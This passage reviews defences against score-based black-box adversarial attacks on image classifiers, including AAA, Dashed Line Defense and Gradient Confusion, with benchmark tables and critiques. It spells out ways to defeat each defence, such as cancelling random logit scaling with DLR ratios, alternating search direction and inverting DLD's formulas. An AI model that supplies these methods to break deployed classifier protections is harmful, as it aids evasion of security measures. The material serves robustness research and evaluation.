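*Random Logit Scaling* randomises the scores instead of the image. For each query, the defence multiplies all the logits by the same random positive factor $m$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the label does not change, but the reported confidence does. If the correct class's logit is 2 higher than that of its only serious rival, its probability is 73% when $m = 0.5$ and almost 100% when $m = 10$.

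The paper argues that this works against score-based attacks in general, whatever loss they use, because it corrupts the scores on which every such loss depends. However, a common factor cancels when the attacker divides one gap between logits by another:

$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

Croce and Hein's DLR loss is a ratio of this kind. An attacker who receives every class's probability can take logarithms and compute the DLR loss, which removes the random factor without repeating a query. This works only if the service reports small probabilities precisely, because rounding them to zero would make the ratio impossible to compute.

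### Reversing the slope of the loss

Repeating a query is useless if the defence always gives the same answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence of this type, known as AAA. It divides the margin loss into intervals of length $\tau = 6$ and reverses the slope within each one. If the true loss $L$ lies in an interval that starts at $B$, the linear version aims to show the attacker

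$$L' = 2B + \tau - L$$

AAA makes a true loss of 5 appear as 1 and a true loss of 4 appear as 2. An attacker who makes progress by lowering the loss from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise and discards the change. AAA produces these values by adjusting the logits in 100 small optimization steps. It also keeps the top class's probability close to a calibrated value, one that matches how often the classifier is right.

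On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255 and 2,500 queries per image, Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. With AAA, accuracy under attack was 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. AAA kept accuracy without attack at about 94.8% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52% to 2.46%.

An attacker who suspects that the slope is reversed can look for higher losses instead. In a test with 100 queries, this lowered AAA's accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which the returned loss rises and falls as a sine wave within each interval, and this version kept 76.41% accuracy.

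The sine version is vulnerable to an attack that alternates between seeking lower losses and seeking higher ones. In *Dashed Line Defense*, the attack switches after 23 attempts in a row bring no improvement. *Random Logit Scaling* describes the same tactic under the name Pendulum attack. Alternating works because each stretch of the sine curve can mislead only one of the two searches.

### Dashed Line Defense

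Dashed Line Defense (DLD), from February 2026, tries to block both directions at once. It also divides the loss into intervals of length $\tau$, but within each interval it switches between two formulas. For a true loss $L$ in an interval that starts at $B$, the returned loss is one of

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{high}} &= B + h\tau + (1-h)(L-B)\\
L_{\text{low}} &= B + h\tau - h(L-B)
\end{aligned}
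$$

The defence cuts the interval into narrow stripes and applies the two formulas to alternate stripes. With the paper's settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, each stripe is 0.12 wide. In the first interval this gives, for example:

| True loss | Formula | Returned loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | Low | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | High | 5.23 |
| 4.75 | Low | 0.38 |
| 4.65 | High | 5.06 |

An attacker who reaches a true loss of 5.00 sees 0.30. Every better image in the same interval has a higher returned loss, so an attacker searching for lower values stops there. An attacker searching for higher values would move on to a true loss of 4.90, see 5.23, and get stuck in the same way.

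The researchers attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with four versions of Square Attack, using a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. These are the accuracies for a Wide ResNet-50:

| Version of the attack | No defence | RND, $\nu = 0.02$ | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
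| Accepts worse images half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Reversing direction removed much of AAA's protection but had almost no effect on DLD. The paper treats DLD's lowest figure, 60.9%, as the defence's worst case. That figure comes from simulated annealing, which often accepts worse images at first but does so less as it runs. The same attack left even the undefended network at 58.1%, so it was too weak to establish a worst case.

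An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ has a much better option. The high formula always gives values in the upper 70% of an interval and the low formula gives values in the lower 30%, so the returned loss reveals which formula produced it. The attacker can then solve for the true loss. A returned value of 0.30 must come from the low formula, which gives

$$L = \frac{1.8 - 0.30}{0.3} = 5$$

This recovers the exact loss from a single query, so the standard attack can proceed as if there were no defence. The argument for DLD is that the attacker can't tell which formula applies, but that holds only while DLD's settings remain secret.

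The paper also analyses a version that picks one of the formulas at random for each query. An attacker can defeat it by submitting the same image until two different answers appear, because the larger answer comes from the high formula, which rises with the true loss. The paper says this takes an average of five queries per image when both formulas are equally likely, but the correct number is three, because the first answer takes one query and the other takes an average of two more.

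### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and DLD change the value of the loss regardless of how it depends on the image. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) uses the classifier's own gradients to decide which scores to return.

The loss here is $f$, the gap between the two highest probabilities. Let $p$ be the true probabilities, $q$ the returned ones, and $\tilde f$ the gap that the attacker sees. The defence looks for the $q$ that minimises

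$$\nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_c |p_c - q_c| \le 0.5$$

The product is large and positive when the two slopes point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the classifier and compute the matrix $J$, which holds the slope of every logit with respect to every colour value.
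2. Compute $g$, the slope of the true gap with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to the image is $Jg$.
3. Assume that the returned scores depend on the image through the same matrix, so that the attacker infers a slope of $J\tilde g$. The product is then $\tilde g \cdot J^{\top}Jg$. For a $\tilde g$ of fixed length, it is lowest when $\tilde g$ points along $-J^{\top}Jg$.
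4. Search for probabilities $q$, within the distortion limit, whose $\tilde g$ comes as close as possible to that direction.
5. Rescale $q$ so that it adds up to one. If a different class has come out on top, swap its probability with that of the original top class.

Step 4 uses the formula for $\tilde g$. If class 1 is on top and class 2 is the runner-up, its entries are

$$\tilde g_1 = q_1(1 - q_1 + q_2), \quad \tilde g_2 = -q_2(1 - q_2 + q_1), \quad \tilde g_c = -q_c(q_1 - q_2)$$

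for every other class $c$. As long as class 1 stays on top, the first entry is positive and the rest are negative or zero, exactly as in the true slope $g$. The defence can therefore turn the slope with respect to the logits, but it cannot reverse it.

The measured angles are consistent with this. For ten ImageNet images, the inferred slope differed from the true one by 24.5° to 84.4°, often by around 50°. For ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed between 25° and 28° over 100 steps of Square Attack, compared with 8° to 10° under AAA.

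If the slope is off by an angle of $\theta$, a comparison made with very small random steps has the wrong sign with probability $\theta/180°$, which is 28% at 50° and 15% at 27°. A step along a slope that is off by 50° still makes 64% as much progress as a step along the true slope. Angles of this size should slow an attack without stopping it.

The measured protection was stronger than that. Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image and found these attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

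| Attack | No defence | RND | Random logit scaling | AAA, sine | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| Square Attack, $\ell_2$ | 87.8% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| SignHunter, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |

Under gradient confusion, successful $\ell_\infty$ Square Attacks took only 11 queries on average. Most attacks either succeeded almost immediately or failed, which a steady change in the slope's direction does not readily explain. Because step 4 runs a separate optimization for each image, the returned scores may also jump between neighbouring images and leave the search stuck.

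On ViT-B/16, a transformer for ImageNet, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it further, to 26.7%. The defence did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images for any of the three networks tested, and it added about 15% to the running time.

The defence did more harm to the confidence scores. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average distortion was 0.58, which means that 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. AAA's average was 0.28. The 0.58 average is above the stated limit of 0.5, and the largest distortion was 1.25. The rescaling and swapping in step 5 may be responsible, since they come after the search that enforces the limit.

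For the adaptive tests, Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack against ViT-B/16 with two added tactics. One averaged ten model outputs per image, and the other, the Pendulum attack, changed direction after ten failed attempts.

| Defence | Success rate with averaging | Success rate with Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

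They compare each defence's higher figure and conclude that gradient confusion is the most robust of the three. But both adaptive attacks did worse against it than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images. Gradient confusion is deterministic, so it gives the same answer all ten times and averaging only uses up queries. The Pendulum attack targets AAA's alternating slopes, which gradient confusion does not have. The results show that two attacks designed for other defences did not work, but not how well an attack designed for gradient confusion would do.

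### Label-only attacks and substitute models

None of the defences that preserve the label can stop an attacker who ignores the scores. *Random Logit Scaling*, *Dashed Line Defense* and Chen and colleagues all acknowledge this. Such a defence can therefore at most make a model as hard to attack as it would be if it returned only labels.

Attacks that use only labels can still be much weaker than those that use scores. Chen and colleagues ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries per image. With a Euclidean bound of 1.5, accuracy was still 94.10% under RamBo but fell to 0.31% under Square Attack, which uses scores. With a bound of 2.5, RamBo reduced accuracy to 10.38%. At this query limit, forcing an attacker to use labels alone thus gave almost complete protection against small changes but little against larger ones.

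Attackers can also use a substitute model to get around distorted scores. Chen and colleagues tested AAA against QueryNet, which trains substitute networks on the target's outputs and uses them to guide its queries. After 2,500 queries, the network defended by AAA was 49.63% accurate, compared with 80.59% under Square Attack, though the undefended network was only 0.03% accurate. QueryNet needs a large collection of suitable images, which not every attacker has.

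### The dispute over robustness to queries alone

Chen and colleagues argue that defending a model against query attacks is a different goal from making it robust in the worst case. Someone attacking a commercial service sees only what the service returns, so altering the scores is a direct way to stop the attack. Adversarial training protects against more kinds of attack, but in their CIFAR-10 test it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost eight percentage points, while AAA did not lower it. They add that an outsider doesn't know which defence is in place and would need queries and effort to find out. Qin and colleagues similarly leave transfer attacks aside because outsiders rarely have the target's training data.

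On this view, a defence that raises the number of queries an attack needs is worthwhile even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds, because each query costs money and gives a detector such as Blacklight another chance to notice the attack.

The argument against these defences extends Athalye and colleagues' criticism of obfuscated gradients. Distorted scores mask finite differences, the changes in loss between nearby queries, just as the older defences masked gradients. Anyone who obtains the weights can ignore the distortion and attack the original classifier, and adversarial images made using a similar network transfer as well as they would without the distortion. Chen and colleagues concede both points, though they consider transfer attacks impractical for outsiders.

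The two sides disagree mainly about what an attacker can be expected to know. If the model and the defence stay secret, the query counts are a fair measure of protection, but only against the attacks tested. The record so far is a reason for caution. AAA's sine version withstood its developers' adaptive attacks, but a simple change of direction later weakened it. DLD withstood that change of direction, but anyone who knows two numbers can invert its formulas.

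A defender can also take the simpler option of returning only the label. This stops score-based attacks completely but, like distorting the scores, leaves label-only attacks possible. The case for distorting the scores therefore depends on how useful they remain to honest users. The case is strongest for AAA because it made the confidence scores more accurate, whereas gradient confusion moved them furthest from their original values.

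### Checking a model with distorted scores

When a defence distorts the scores attackers see, a score-based gradient-free attack cannot be used to check the results of a gradient attack. The defence is designed to make score-based attacks fail, so their failure is not evidence that adversarial examples are rare.

AAA shows how large the error can be. Under Square Attack, a CIFAR-10 network kept 80.59% accuracy with AAA and 0.09% without it. AAA hardly changes any labels, so nearly all the images that fooled the undefended network would also fool the defended one. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the defended network's obscurity to Square Attack is about 80 percentage points.

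The usual comparison of attacks would not reveal that a defence is distorting the scores. If a researcher ran PGD on the original classifier and Square Attack on the defended one, PGD would do far better, which normally counts as evidence against masking. If the researcher ran both attacks on the defended classifier, both could fail, because the altered scores can mislead PGD too. Chen and colleagues warn that AAA would raise a model's accuracy under AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner".

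For a defence that preserves the label, the researcher can remove the distortion by attacking the original classifier with PGD and a score-based attack, then submitting the resulting images to the defended model and checking only the labels. RND needs a different test because its noise can change the label. The researcher should average gradients over the noise, as in EOT, and submit each adversarial image several times.
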